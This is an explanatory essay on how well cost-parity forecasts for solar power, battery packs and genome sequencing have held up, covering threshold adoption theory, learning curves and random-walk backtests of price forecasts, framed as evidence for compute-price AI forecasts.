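# How accurate have cost-parity forecasts been? The record across technologies and its lessons for AI forecasts based on the price of compute

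## What a cost-parity forecast claims

A cost-parity forecast is a prediction that a technology will spread, or transform something, once its price falls below a stated threshold. This threshold price is usually the price of whatever the technology would replace, though forecasters often use a round number in its place.

Three of these lines are much better known than the rest. For solar power, the line is grid parity, the point at which electricity from solar panels costs no more than electricity from the grid. *A review of grid parity assessment for solar photovoltaics* describes it as the technology's competitive tipping point. For electric cars, the line is a battery pack price of $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity. The energy research firm BloombergNEF, in *Battery Pack Prices Cited Below $100/kWh for the First Time in 2020* (2020), estimated that at roughly this price carmakers could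 sell mass-market electric cars in some markets at the same price and margin as petrol cars. For genomics, the line is the $1,000 genome, a goal that the geneticist Howard Jacob (2014), in *The $1,000 Genome Is Here*, traced to a December 2001 retreat of the U.S. National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI).

Several well-known forecasts of powerful AI have the same form. Forecasters estimate how much computation such a machine would need, project how many arithmetic operations a dollar will buy each year, and predict that the machine will arrive in the first year somebody can afford that much computation. The accuracy of older cost-parity forecasts is therefore some evidence about how far to trust the newer ones.

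### Four claims in one forecast

A cost-parity forecast combines four claims. The threshold claim is that a technology can compete once its price falls to a certain level, for example that an electric car can compete when battery packs cost $100 per kilowatt-hour, and not only when they cost $60. The date claim is that the price will first fall below that threshold in a particular year. The adoption claim is that use will then rise sharply, and the impact claim is that the wider world will change as a result.

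All four appear in the U.S. government's SunShot Initiative, which set out in 2011 to cut the price of solar systems by about 75% within the decade. The U.S. Department of Energy's *SunShot Vision Study* (2012) used a separate line for each market: $1 per watt for large plants selling wholesale, $1.25 for commercial roofs and $1.50 for homes, against 2010 prices of $4, $5 and $6. The lines differ because a rooftop system competes with the retail price its owner pays, which is higher than the wholesale price. The study assumed, rather than predicted, that prices would reach these lines by the crossing date of 2020, and modelled what would follow. Solar would grow from less than 0.1% of U.S. electricity demand in 2010 to about 14% by 2030 and 27% by 2050. Carbon dioxide emissions from the power sector would be 8% lower in 2030 than in a reference case with moderate price cuts.

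Forecasts of adoption and of its impact can move in opposite directions. In February 2016, in *Electric vehicles to be 35% of global new car sales by 2040* (2016), Bloomberg New Energy Finance (now BloombergNEF) expected electric cars to displace 13 million barrels of oil a day by 2040. Seventeen months later, in *Electric Vehicles to Accelerate to 54% of New Car Sales by 2040* (2017), it raised the sales share by more than half but cut the oil displaced to 8 million barrels a day. Oil savings depend on how far people drive and how much fuel the replaced cars would have burned, as well as on how many electric cars people buy.

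Forecasters also state some of the four claims far more precisely than others. When NHGRI (2004) announced its first grants for cheaper sequencing, sequencing a genome cost at least $10 million. The agency expected technologies that could do it for about $100,000 within five years, a forecast that can be checked. It gave no date for the $1,000 genome, saying only "ultimately". Its director, Francis Collins, said that lower costs would eventually "revolutionize the practice of medicine", but gave no date or quantity. In early 2014, Jacob thought a new machine from the sequencing company Illumina had brought the $1,000 genome, but wrote in the same article that routine clinical use had not yet arrived.

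### How to score the claims

Because the claims can fail separately, each needs its own mark.

| Mark | Threshold price | Crossing date | Adoption and impact claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | The technology competes while its price is still above the line | The price crosses more than a year before the stated date | The stated change arrives more than a year ahead |
| On time | It starts to compete at about the line | The price crosses within a year of the date, or inside a stated range | The change arrives within a year of the date, or inside a stated range |
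| Late | It competes only once the price is well below the line | The price crosses more than a year after the date, or has missed the date and is still heading for the line | The change arrives more than a year after the date, or has missed it and is still under way |
| Never | It fails to compete at any price it reaches | The price stalls above the line, or the product leaves the market | The price crosses and the change does not follow |
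| Too vague to score | The forecaster gave no line, or no rival to compare with | The forecaster gave no date, or did not say which price | The forecaster gave no quantity or no date |

The one-year margin is a convention. It is lenient for a forecast made three years ahead and harsh for one made thirty years ahead, so the size of a miss matters more than its label. Claims whose dates are still in the future are not scored. If the price never reaches the line, the adoption and impact claims are untested, and the forecaster deserves neither credit nor blame for them. If many people adopt a technology before its price reaches the line, the adoption forecast may look good even though the reasoning behind it was wrong.

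SunShot shows why one overall grade would mislead. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The SunShot Initiative* reports the department's announcement on 12 September 2017 that utility-scale solar had reached its target of $0.06 per kilowatt-hour, three years ahead of schedule. That target counts as met early, but the department was then still working towards its 2020 residential and commercial targets, and the 14% share of demand is not due until 2030.

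### Parity at the till and parity over a lifetime

"Cheaper than" can mean two things. A product reaches sticker parity when it costs no more to buy than its rival, and lifetime parity when it costs no more to buy and run for as long as its owner keeps it.

An LED bulb that costs $10 and draws 10 watts can be a much better buy than an incandescent bulb that costs $1 and draws 60 watts, even if the LED's purchase price never falls to $1. If a household uses either bulb for 1,000 hours a year and pays $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the incandescent bulb uses 60 kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $9.00, and the LED uses 10, which cost $1.50. The LED therefore saves $7.50 a year and recovers its extra $9 purchase price in 9 / 7.50 = 1.2 years, or a little sooner if the incandescent bulb burns out and needs replacing. After five years, the household with the LED has spent $17.50 and the household with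 the incandescent bulb has spent $46.

The threshold price depends on the buyer's patience. Ignoring replacements and interest, a buyer who wants the money back within T years will pay up to $1 + $7.50 × T for the LED. That is $8.50 for a buyer who will wait one year and $38.50 for one who will wait five. A buyer who considers only the purchase price will pay up to $1. The threshold also depends on use. In a cupboard where the light burns for 100 hours a year, the same LED takes 12 years to pay back. A forecast that LED bulbs will take off "at parity" could refer to any of these thresholds.

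The usual test of grid parity compares the retail price of electricity with the levelised cost of solar power, meaning the average cost of each kilowatt-hour over the system's whole life. A household that invests on this basis waits 15 to 20 years to recover its money. PV Tech's *Grid Parity*, an industry commentary from around 2012, gave the example of a home in southern Germany with a 4-kilowatt system that could use only 49% of the output itself and earned nothing for the rest. To recover their money within eight years, the owners could pay no more than €1,000 per kilowatt for the system. If they would wait about sixteen years, they could pay €2,000. The commentary complained that parity had already arrived in Germany, Italy, Spain, Hawaii and at least a dozen other markets without the promised surge in demand. This is thin evidence about adoption because it covers only the first few years,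 but the arithmetic shows how a market can be at parity by the standard definition and still not at a price its customers would accept.

Forecasters of electric cars distinguished parity in lifetime cost from parity in sticker price. Bloomberg New Energy Finance's 2016 study forecast lifetime parity in the mid-2020s and expected electric cars to stay at or below 5% of sales in most markets until then, except where subsidies closed the cost gap. Its 2017 forecast put sticker parity in most countries between 2025 and 2029 and described it as arguably more important for buyers' psychology. This is plausible for private motorists, but bus companies keep accounts of their running costs. BloombergNEF judged in *Increase in Battery Prices Could Affect EV Progress* (2022) that lifetime cost matters most for buses and delivery vans, which were already at or near parity in many places.

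### Which price, in which money, and where

Price is what the buyer pays and cost is what the maker spends, and the gap between them changes. BloombergNEF reported gross margins of up to 20% at leading battery makers in 2020. By 2022 margins were thinner, which the firm took as a sign that makers had absorbed part of a jump in material costs. A price can therefore fall below a parity threshold because sellers give up profit, and rise back above it when they recover that profit. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) reported that the price of packs for stationary storage fell 45% in 2025, to $70 per kilowatt-hour, amid overcapacity in China. A year later it was $89. McKerracher (2025), in *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*, argued, though, that a slight dip in margins could not explain all of the 2025 fall in the average pack price, and also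 credited real gains in efficiency.

For genomes, the problem is what the cost includes. NHGRI's widely copied figure for the cost of a genome covers labour, chemicals, overheads and instruments written off over three years. It leaves out quality control and, as NHGRI explains, the work of finding and interpreting the variants in a sequence. A hospital has to pay for that work before the sequence can help a patient.

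A cost-parity threshold can be nominal, stated in the money of each year, or real, adjusted for inflation. SunShot's thresholds are in 2010 dollars, so inflation does not change their real value. The $100 per kWh threshold for battery packs is nominal, and BloombergNEF acknowledged in 2022 that it was over a decade old and did not fully account for inflation. At 2.5% inflation a year, $100 in 2012 corresponds to about $141 in 2026. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) reports an average pack price of $117 per kWh, which is above the nominal threshold but well below the threshold adjusted for inflation since 2012.

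BloombergNEF restates past prices in current dollars but does not adjust its $100 threshold. Its 2025 survey put the average price of packs for battery-electric cars at $99. Its 2026 survey put the average at $104, a rise of 2%, and Joule Post calculates from this that the restated 2025 price was about $102. The 2025 price was therefore below the threshold when first published and above it a year later. Such restatements matter only when a price is approaching its threshold slowly. NHGRI's sequencing figures are not corrected for inflation, as Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* notes, but the correction would be trivial next to a fall from $10 million to around $1,000.

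Buyers pay regional prices, which can be far from the global average. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, gives the 2026 averages per kilowatt-hour as $88 in China, $130 in Europe and $145 in North America, where tariffs and local production raised the price. Only China is below the parity threshold, and the other two are far above it. Car prices show a similar split. McKerracher found in 2025 that electric cars in China had reached price parity in almost every segment, while in Europe and North America they still cost more than petrol cars. BloombergNEF had already suggested in 2022 that parity is better thought of as a range than as a fixed threshold, since premium electric cars were arguably at parity when car packs averaged $138. A fair score uses the measure the forecaster named. In 2020 BloombergNEF forecast a global average across all uses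 of $101 by 2023, and by that measure the crossing is late.

### The experience curve

Most crossing dates for manufactured goods come from an experience curve, the pattern in which unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles. Wright noticed this pattern in aeroplane manufacture in 1936, and economists often call it Wright's law. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the standard form, in which cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −α, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−α). *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the usual explanation, which is that firms find improvements as they gain experience, and production is a proxy for that experience.

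Suppose the learning rate is 20% and the price has to halve to reach parity. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by 20%, so halving it takes about 3.1 doublings, which would bring cumulative production to about 8.6 times its current level. If cumulative production grows by 30% a year, parity is a little over 8 years away. If it grows by 15% a year, parity is more than 15 years away at the same learning rate.

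The main alternative is to extrapolate over time, assuming that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, as in Moore's law for computer chips. The two methods often give similar answers. Sahal showed in 1979 that if production grows exponentially and cost falls exponentially, Wright's law follows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out the bumps in yearly output and is hard to distinguish from a steady trend. The choice of method may therefore matter little for predicting the date of cost parity, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to subsidise early buyers. Extra purchases bring the date forward if experience drives the cost down, but have no effect if cost simply falls with time.

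In 2022, BloombergNEF used a learning rate when it moved the date it expected average battery pack prices to fall below $100 per kilowatt-hour from 2024 to 2026. A date calculated this way depends on a sales forecast, because prices will fall that far only if enough people buy packs while they still cost more.

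## Why crossing a price line might, or might not, set off rapid change

Forecasters can use an experience curve to estimate when a price will cross a line, but not how buyers will respond. Predicting adoption requires a separate theory. Economists have had one since the 1960s, and its basic form gives little reason to expect sales to jump at any particular price. Forecasters who expect a jump must also assume that buyers are very alike, that the price is falling very fast, or that each sale makes the next one easier.

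### The reaper and the break-even farm

The theory grew out of the question of why American farmers took so long to adopt the reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Obed Hussey patented one in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick followed in 1834, but farmers did not buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s. *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016) reports that McCormick sold two machines in 1840, seven in 1842 and 29 in 1843. In 1859 he and his brothers sold more than 5,000.

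Economists at the time mostly attributed such delays to information spreading slowly. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1966 that even well-informed farmers had good reason to wait. A reaper cost the same on a small farm as on a large one, but the wages it saved rose with the acreage of grain, so buying one made sense only above a break-even acreage. Suppose a machine costs $30 a year to own and saves 60 cents in wages per acre. It breaks even at 50 acres. If harvest wages rise by a quarter, it saves 75 cents per acre and breaks even at 40 acres.

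Guinnane and Wright (2023), in *Paul Allen David*, a memoir of the economist, explain that reapers became cheaper and harvest wages rose before the boom, while farms grew as settlers cleared more land. A student paper, *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, relays David's estimates. Around 1850 a reaper broke even at about 46 acres of grain, some 21 acres more than the average farm planted. A few years later the gap was only 5 acres. If these numbers are right, the boom began while the average farm still planted too little grain to justify a reaper. This was possible because many farms were larger than average.

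Historians have since found faults in the reaper study. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, sampled McCormick's sales ledgers and found that joint buyers bought 24% of the reapers in 1854 and 23% in 1859. Farmers could spread a reaper's cost over more acreage by sharing it with neighbours or by cutting other people's grain for a fee, so a farm's own size did not determine whether a reaper was worth having. Olmstead also rejected David's assumption that the machine had changed little since 1833. The early reapers were heavy and unreliable, and part of the boom came from later improvements.

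Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, tested the theory more strictly in Ontario. David had compared the break-even acreage with the average farm, but Pomfret compared it with the whole distribution of farm sizes to predict how many reapers farmers would own. His estimates followed the actual path of adoption. Improvements in the machine's design contributed most, followed by growth in the scale of farming, then changes in wages and machine prices. These results support the threshold theory but weaken the case for forecasts based on price alone. Pomfret found no evidence that Ontario farmers shared reapers, though he acknowledged that he was far from proving they did not.

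### One line for many buyers

The price counterpart of the break-even acreage is the reservation price, the most a buyer will pay. A farm that would save $48 a year with a reaper has a reservation price of $48 a year. *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David 2003) sets out the general model, in which the share of potential buyers who have adopted a technology at any moment is the share whose reservation price exceeds the current price. As the price falls, buyers adopt in order, starting with those whose reservation prices are highest. Adoption takes time even though every buyer in the model is informed and rational.

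How long adoption takes depends on how widely buyers' reservation prices vary and how fast the price falls. Suppose the median buyer would pay $100 and the natural logarithms of reservation prices follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 16% of buyers have adopted when the price reaches $165, half at $100, and 84% at $61. Going from 16% to 84% requires the logarithm of the price to fall by 1.0. That takes 10 years if the price falls by about 9.5% a year (0.10 in log terms), and 1.2 years if it falls by about 57% a year (0.84 in log terms). Few products get cheaper that quickly, although genome sequencing came close in the decade after 2004.

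The table shows what an observer would see in the year centred on the moment the price passes $100, and in the preceding year.

| Standard deviation of log reservation prices | Yearly fall in log price | Years from 16% to 84% adoption | Buyers who adopt in the year before | Buyers who adopt in the crossing year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 10 | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 1.2 | 19% | 60% |
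| 0.1 | 0.10 | 2 | 24% | 38% |

When buyers vary and the price falls slowly, nobody could tell from sales alone that it had crossed the line. A single price line for such a market stands for a range of prices, here more than $100 wide even if we ignore the most and least eager buyers. Adoption can look sudden if the price falls through that range very quickly or if buyers are nearly identical. As David points out, identical firms would all choose the same date, and only the speed of deliveries would spread out their purchases.

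Parity on average cost falls in the middle of the shift from one technology to another. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) explains, using cars as the example, that when two technologies cost the same on average and consumers differ, half of consumers choose each. A forecast that use will rise sharply after parity therefore misses the half of the change that comes before it.

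David also shows that adoption follows an S-shaped curve if log reservation prices have a convenient bell-shaped distribution and the technology's price falls by a steady percentage. The curve's steepness is the product of how tightly the reservation prices cluster and how fast the price falls, so halving the spread of log reservation prices has the same effect as doubling the rate of decline. Steepness therefore doesn't measure how profitable the technology is, and a fast rollout is not proof of a large cost advantage.

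A single buyer can also have several price lines, one for each use. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* describes how farmers quickly adopted tractors for a narrow set of tasks but made little use of them for others until manufacturers developed more general machines. In *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, Olmstead and Rhode found a long intermediate stage in which farms used both horses and tractors.

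### What blunts a crossing

The price of a technology is often only part of what it costs to use. If the technology makes up 40% of the total cost, halving its price cuts the total by 20%. The technology is then 25% of the new total, so halving its price again cuts that total by only 12.5%. Even if the technology were free, 60% of the original cost would remain. In the market described above, if buyers' reservation prices apply to the whole package and 16% of buyers have already adopted, making the technology free would raise adoption only to about 51%.

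Hybrid corn, which American farmers took up from the 1930s, came with many complementary costs, so two farms facing the same seed price could reasonably make opposite choices. The new seed gave its full yield only with more fertiliser and water, as David explains, and that could mean buying fertiliser tanks and digging new wells. The extra nutrients also fed weeds, which the farmer had to suppress. And because farmers had to buy hybrid seed from a seed company every year, a family needed enough cash to buy again after a failed harvest.

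British farmers had a similar problem with the reaper. Many would have had to drain their land and lay out their fields again before the machine could work well, and tenants and landlords would have had to agree on who would pay. On David's figures, reported by Guinnane and Wright, the whole investment would not have repaid a loan at 3.5% interest before 1875.

The cost of complementary changes can delay a technology's impact even longer than its adoption. The main inventions in electric power date from the 1880s, but American factories saw the resulting surge in productivity only in the 1920s. The surge required central power stations and single-storey factories that let owners arrange machines to suit the flow of materials. Guinnane and Wright note that firms gained little from simply installing the new technology and much more from reorganising work around it.

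Competitors can also move the price line, because a threshold price usually reflects what the incumbent technology costs at the time of the forecast. If a new technology costs twice as much as the incumbent and its price falls by 0.10 a year in log terms, parity is 6.9 years away when the incumbent's price stays constant and 11.6 years away when it falls by 0.04 a year. The falling incumbent price also lengthens the time adoption takes to go from 16% to 84%, from 10 years to 16.7, provided that reservation prices fall along with it.

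Incumbents can often cut their prices. The owner of a power plant that has already repaid its construction cost can profitably sell at any price above its running costs. A new technology may even make the old one cheaper. If electric cars displaced enough oil to lower its price, petrol cars would cost less to run. The old technology can also become more expensive, as hand harvesting did when wages were rising. Many models leave out such changes. David, in a model of how diffusion affects productivity, assumes for simplicity that the old technique never improves. Solar power faces another obstacle called value deflation, which means that each additional panel is worth less as solar generation grows.

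A falling price also gives buyers a reason to wait. David says that, under a rule he derived with Olsen, a firm should buy a long-lasting machine when the yearly gain from it equals the interest on its price plus the expected fall in that price over the year. Suppose a machine costs $1,000, interest is 5% and the price falls by 10% a year. Waiting a year saves $50 in interest and $100 on the purchase, so the firm should wait unless the machine would earn at least $150 a year. With a stable price, $50 would be enough.

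The same rule lowers reservation prices. A firm that would gain $100 a year from the machine would pay up to $2,000 if it expected a stable price, but only about $667 if it expected the price to keep falling by 10% a year. At about that rate, the price takes some 11 years to fall from $2,000 to $667. If all buyers share the same interest rate and expectations, waiting delays all adoption without spreading it over a longer period. The delay is shorter for goods that wear out quickly. David and Olsen set out their model in 1984, and *A Discrete Choice Framework for Modeling and Forecasting The Adoption and Diffusion* (2017) cites a 1996 threshold model with the same trade-off. Fast price declines therefore have opposing effects on a forecast, because they steepen adoption but also give buyers more reason to wait.

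### What can turn a slope into a cliff

In the analysis so far, the price falls for reasons outside the market. With learning by doing, sales also lower the price, which can lead to more sales. Suppose that producers have a learning rate of 20%, pass all their savings on to buyers, and have no earlier production to learn from. A 1% rise in cumulative sales then cuts the price by about 0.32%. In the market with a standard deviation of 0.5, the effect of this cut depends on how many people have already bought. At 2% adoption, it raises the number of adopters by about 1.6%, which is more than the 1% rise that caused it, so learning alone can sustain growth. The increase is about 1% at 16% adoption and about 0.5% at 50%. Above 16%, learning can no longer sustain growth alone, but it still amplifies the effect of any outside fall in price, roughly doubling it at 50% adoption.

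In this example, the self-sustaining stretch of adoption occurs at prices above $165, long before the price falls to the median buyer's $100. The example also shows why a promising technology can fail to start. If early production costs are too high for even the most eager buyers, nobody buys, and producers gain no experience. David's work with Olsen describes how adoption can remain stuck at the beginning even though it would sustain itself past a critical take-off point. Reaching that point might require help from outside the market, such as a subsidy. Adoption can also start and then stop before everyone has bought. This feedback loop does not exist if cost simply falls with time, regardless of adoption.

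Network effects create a different feedback loop, because a telephone or a payment app is worth more when other people have one. In the model in *Pricing Problems in Adoption of New Technologies* (2025), a person's benefit from adopting rises with the share of people who already have, falls with the price, and varies randomly from person to person. Having more users therefore raises adoption, as a lower price would. With one illustrative choice of weights and the price held constant, about 2% of non-users would adopt in each period when nobody yet had the product, and 27% would once half the population had it.

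The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that small differences in people's preferences can determine how far adoption spreads. Suppose each of 100 people will adopt once a certain number of others have. The first person needs nobody else to adopt, the second needs one other person, and so on up to 99. The first person adopts, which prompts the second, and eventually all 100 adopt. But if the second person needs two others instead of one, nobody follows the first. The average preference has hardly changed, but adoption drops from 100% to 1%. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of research on abrupt change, uses Granovetter's model to explain how a market can stay at low adoption for a long time and then shift quickly once it has a critical mass of adopters. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* adds that a slight change in how varied a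 group is can also have a large effect.

Tipping-point claims depend on this kind of feedback. A market has a tipping point if a small push past some level sets off growth that continues without further help. The push can come from a falling price, a subsidy or a change in fashion, and the level need not be near cost parity.

Some models do produce a critical price. In *Percolation-Based Model of New-Product Diffusion with Macroscopic Feedback Effects*, consumers occupy the squares of a grid and the product spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Reservation prices are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, so at a price of 0.45, 55% of consumers are willing to buy. Without further feedback, the product does not spread far at that price, because the willing consumers form isolated clusters separated by unwilling ones. Below a price of about 0.407, when more than 59% are willing, the clusters join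 up and the product can cross the whole grid. In the plain threshold model, the same price change would raise adoption only from 55% to 59%. *Linking Consumer Opinions with Reservation Prices in an Agent-Based Model*, in which consumers influence one another's opinion of a product, also has a critical price above which an innovation cannot spread. Both models simulate artificial consumers, so they show that a critical price is possible but not that any real market has one.

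The economist W. Brian Arthur studied competition between technologies with increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Suppose one type of buyer values technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, while another type values A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once A leads by more than 20 users, even buyers who prefer B choose A, and the market locks in. Which technology wins may depend on the chance order in which early buyers arrive.

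With increasing returns, a newcomer that gains a lead may take the whole market. But a newcomer facing an incumbent with many users has to be much cheaper before anyone switches, so reaching cost parity may not be enough. David argued that the QWERTY keyboard survived because typists had learned it and manufacturers built machines to match. Critics replied, as Guinnane and Wright recount, that if a better layout offered large gains, somebody would have found a way to profit from the change.

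### Telling a cliff from a slope

A national sales curve cannot show which of these accounts is right. In the 1960s the economist Edwin Mansfield explained S-shaped adoption as a contagion, in which users pass information to non-users they meet. David shows that a threshold model with a steadily falling price produces the same curve. Only the threshold model makes price the cause, so a forecaster who fits an S-curve to past sales learns little about how a lower price would affect adoption.

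Data on individual buyers are much more useful. Heiman, McWilliams and Zilberman (2022), in *Adoption of Innovations*, note that researchers can estimate a threshold model by comparing many buyers at one time or following the same buyers over several years. They most need the distribution of reservation prices, or a measurable stand-in such as farm size for the reaper. If most buyers' reservation prices are close together, a small price change in that range will have a large effect on adoption. Pomfret found such a critical region in Ontario, where changes in wages or average farm size that had made almost no difference began to have much larger effects.

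Comparing regions can help separate the effect of price from the effect of time. If price drives adoption, regions where a technology costs the same relative to its rival should have similar adoption rates, even if they reached that price in different years. If information or imitation drives it, adoption should depend more on how long the technology has been available. If crossing a price line sets off rapid change, adoption should differ sharply between regions on either side of a narrow price range. Researchers would also need to measure complementary costs in each region and check whether product quality or the number of sellers changed at the same time. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* found that the entry of new firms explained the timing of sales takeoffs better than falling prices did.

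A temporary rise in price offers another test. In the plain threshold model, everyone willing to pay the lowest price so far has already bought. If the price then rises, only replacement sales should continue until it falls below its previous low. Continued sales to new buyers would point to some other cause, such as spreading information, a better product, network effects or rising incomes. This test only works if sales records separate first purchases from replacements, and many do not.

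## Backtests: how well trend models and experts have predicted costs

A forecaster first has to predict when a price will cross a threshold. Researchers have tested these predictions more thoroughly than those about adoption and impact, because old price records allow hindcasts. In a hindcast, a researcher forecasts prices using only the data available by some past year, then compares the forecasts with what happened. Simple trend models have mostly done better than experts in these tests, but even a good trend model leaves most crossing dates uncertain by several years.

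### Price as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's price as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the log price in year t, μ is the drift, and n(t) is that year's shock. The shock is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility. The drift is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. For solar modules from 1980 to 2013, the drift was −0.10, a fall of about 10% in a typical year, and the volatility was 0.15. With those numbers, the price should rise in about one year out of four.

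The random walk model treats price shocks as permanent. If a silicon shortage makes solar modules 20% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%. The older method fits a straight line through the log prices and treats the shortage as a temporary departure from that trend. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk model forecasts more accurately on average, especially a few years ahead.

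Each forecast extends the average of the last m yearly changes in log price into the future. That average depends only on the first and last prices in the period, so an unusual price at either end makes the forecast too steep or too shallow.

The error τ years ahead has two sources. Each year's shock adds K² to the variance of the log price, so τ years of shocks add τK². The forecaster has also misjudged the drift. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and a forecast τ years ahead multiplies the mistake by τ, which adds τ²K²/m. Together they give

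variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Accumulated shocks contribute more to forecast error than misjudged drift does at short horizons. The two contribute equally when the horizon is as long as the data record, and beyond that misjudged drift contributes more. For solar modules, with 33 yearly changes in the record, the standard deviation of the error ten years ahead is 0.54 in log terms, or a factor of 1.7 in either direction. With only five yearly changes, the factor would be 2.3. Volatility must also be estimated, which raises the expected squared error further when the record is short.

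### Testing the model on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept 53. From each run of six consecutive yearly prices, they estimated the drift and volatility, then forecast each later year up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 hindcasts. They divided each error by the volatility estimated at the time to compare slow, steady products like milk with fast, erratic ones like memory chips.

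The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that shocks are correlated over time, so an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with one correlation parameter shared by all technologies, the predicted errors closely matched the actual ones for forecasts three to twenty years ahead.

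They chose the value of that parameter, 0.63, to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that one value worked across nearly all horizons and that the scaled errors followed the predicted bell-shaped distribution. But when they estimated the parameter directly from the price records, the average was only 0.25, too low to explain the errors. Something else, such as occasional changes in the drift, may be adding to them.

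But such changes cannot have been very common. Forecasts improved as the researchers used longer histories, up to the main test's maximum of 16 yearly changes. If trends had broken often, adding older data would have made the forecasts worse. The forecasts also showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, although few technologies had records long enough to test this.

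The results apply only to technologies that improve. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 because their costs showed no statistically significant decline, among them crude oil, petrol, maize, gas-fired power and nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. They selected using the full records, which a forecaster in the middle of the period would not have had. The hindcasts therefore measure how well a trend predicts the cost of a technology already known to keep getting cheaper. A forecaster with a new technology also has to allow for the chance that its cost will not fall. About a fifth of this sample showed no significant decline, and the true share may be higher, since researchers seldom compile cost curves for products that failed to improve.

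Of the remaining 53 series, 39 are chemicals or metals. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it stops just before the 1970s oil shocks increased raw material prices.

### From a price forecast to a crossing date

Farmer and Lafond forecast prices, but their model can also be used to estimate when a price will cross a threshold. If L is the logarithm of the ratio of the current price to the threshold price, and v is the yearly fall in the log price, the average wait until the crossing is L/v years.

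The spread around that date comes from the shocks. After L/v years, they have added K² × L/v to the variance of the log price. Because the price is falling by v a year, an error of a given size in the log price moves the crossing by that size divided by v. Dividing the variance by v² gives

variance of the wait = L × K² / v³

These expressions are exact for a price that moves continuously and a forecaster who knows the true drift and volatility.

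Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Suppose the threshold was $0.25, in dollars of the same year. L is the natural logarithm of 0.82/0.25, or 1.19. The average wait is therefore 1.19/0.10, or about 12 years, which puts the expected crossing in 2025. The variance is 1.19 × 0.15²/0.10³, or about 27, so the standard deviation is about 5 years. The distribution is lopsided because the crossing can be late by more years than it can be early. There is a 90% chance that it comes between 5.5 and 22 years after 2013.

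The cost of sequencing a genome fell much faster, with v at 0.84 and K at 0.83. For a tenfold fall in cost, L is 2.30, so the average wait is 2.7 years, with a standard deviation of 1.6 years. The price of sequencing was far more erratic than that of solar modules, but it fell so quickly that a given error in the price forecast led to a much smaller error in the date.

A real forecaster must also estimate the drift. For solar modules, 33 yearly changes give a drift of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.026, and an error of that size moves the crossing by about 3 years. Combining the two sources of error raises the standard deviation from 5 years to 6. For sequencing, which had only 12 yearly changes, it rises from 1.6 to 1.8 years. If shocks are also as correlated from year to year as Farmer and Lafond's fit implies, the standard deviations grow to about 8 years for solar and 2.3 for sequencing.

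Few forecasts of a crossing more than a few years away can therefore be accurate to within a year. Even a forecaster who knew the solar drift exactly would come within a year of the date only about 15% of the time. The equivalent figure for the tenfold fall in sequencing cost is about 50%. Solar module prices fell faster than this trend and dropped below $0.25 before 2025, well within the model's predicted range.

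The same calculation for other products, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates, shows how much the answer depends on speed.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log price | Volatility | Average years to halve in price | Standard deviation from shocks (years) | Standard deviation including drift error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Memory chips | 0.45 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
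| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Danish wind turbines | 0.04 | 0.05 | 17 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 35 | 24 | 32 |

Nobody could usefully predict the year in which aluminium will halve in price, but for products that improve quickly, the margin of error is easy to estimate. The standard deviation of the crossing date due to shocks is K/v, the ratio of volatility to the speed of improvement, times the square root of the average wait. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises roughly in proportion to speed, and K/v is usually a little below 1 for technologies that get cheaper by 10% a year or more. The standard deviation in years is therefore roughly the square root of the wait, or about 3 years for a crossing 9 years away, before adding the error in the drift. Crossing dates for solar modules were harder to predict than most because their ratio was 1.5.

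If the threshold is a rival's changing price, the formula still works, with v as the difference between the two rates of decline and K² as the sum of the two squared volatilities, provided the shocks to the two prices are unrelated. Farmer and Lafond considered a rival that cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and on average got no cheaper. Solar would become more likely than not to be the cheaper of the two after about 11 years, in 2024, however volatile the rival's price was. The rival's volatility does widen the margin around the crossing date, from about 5 years if the rival's price never changes to about 7 if it is as volatile as solar's.

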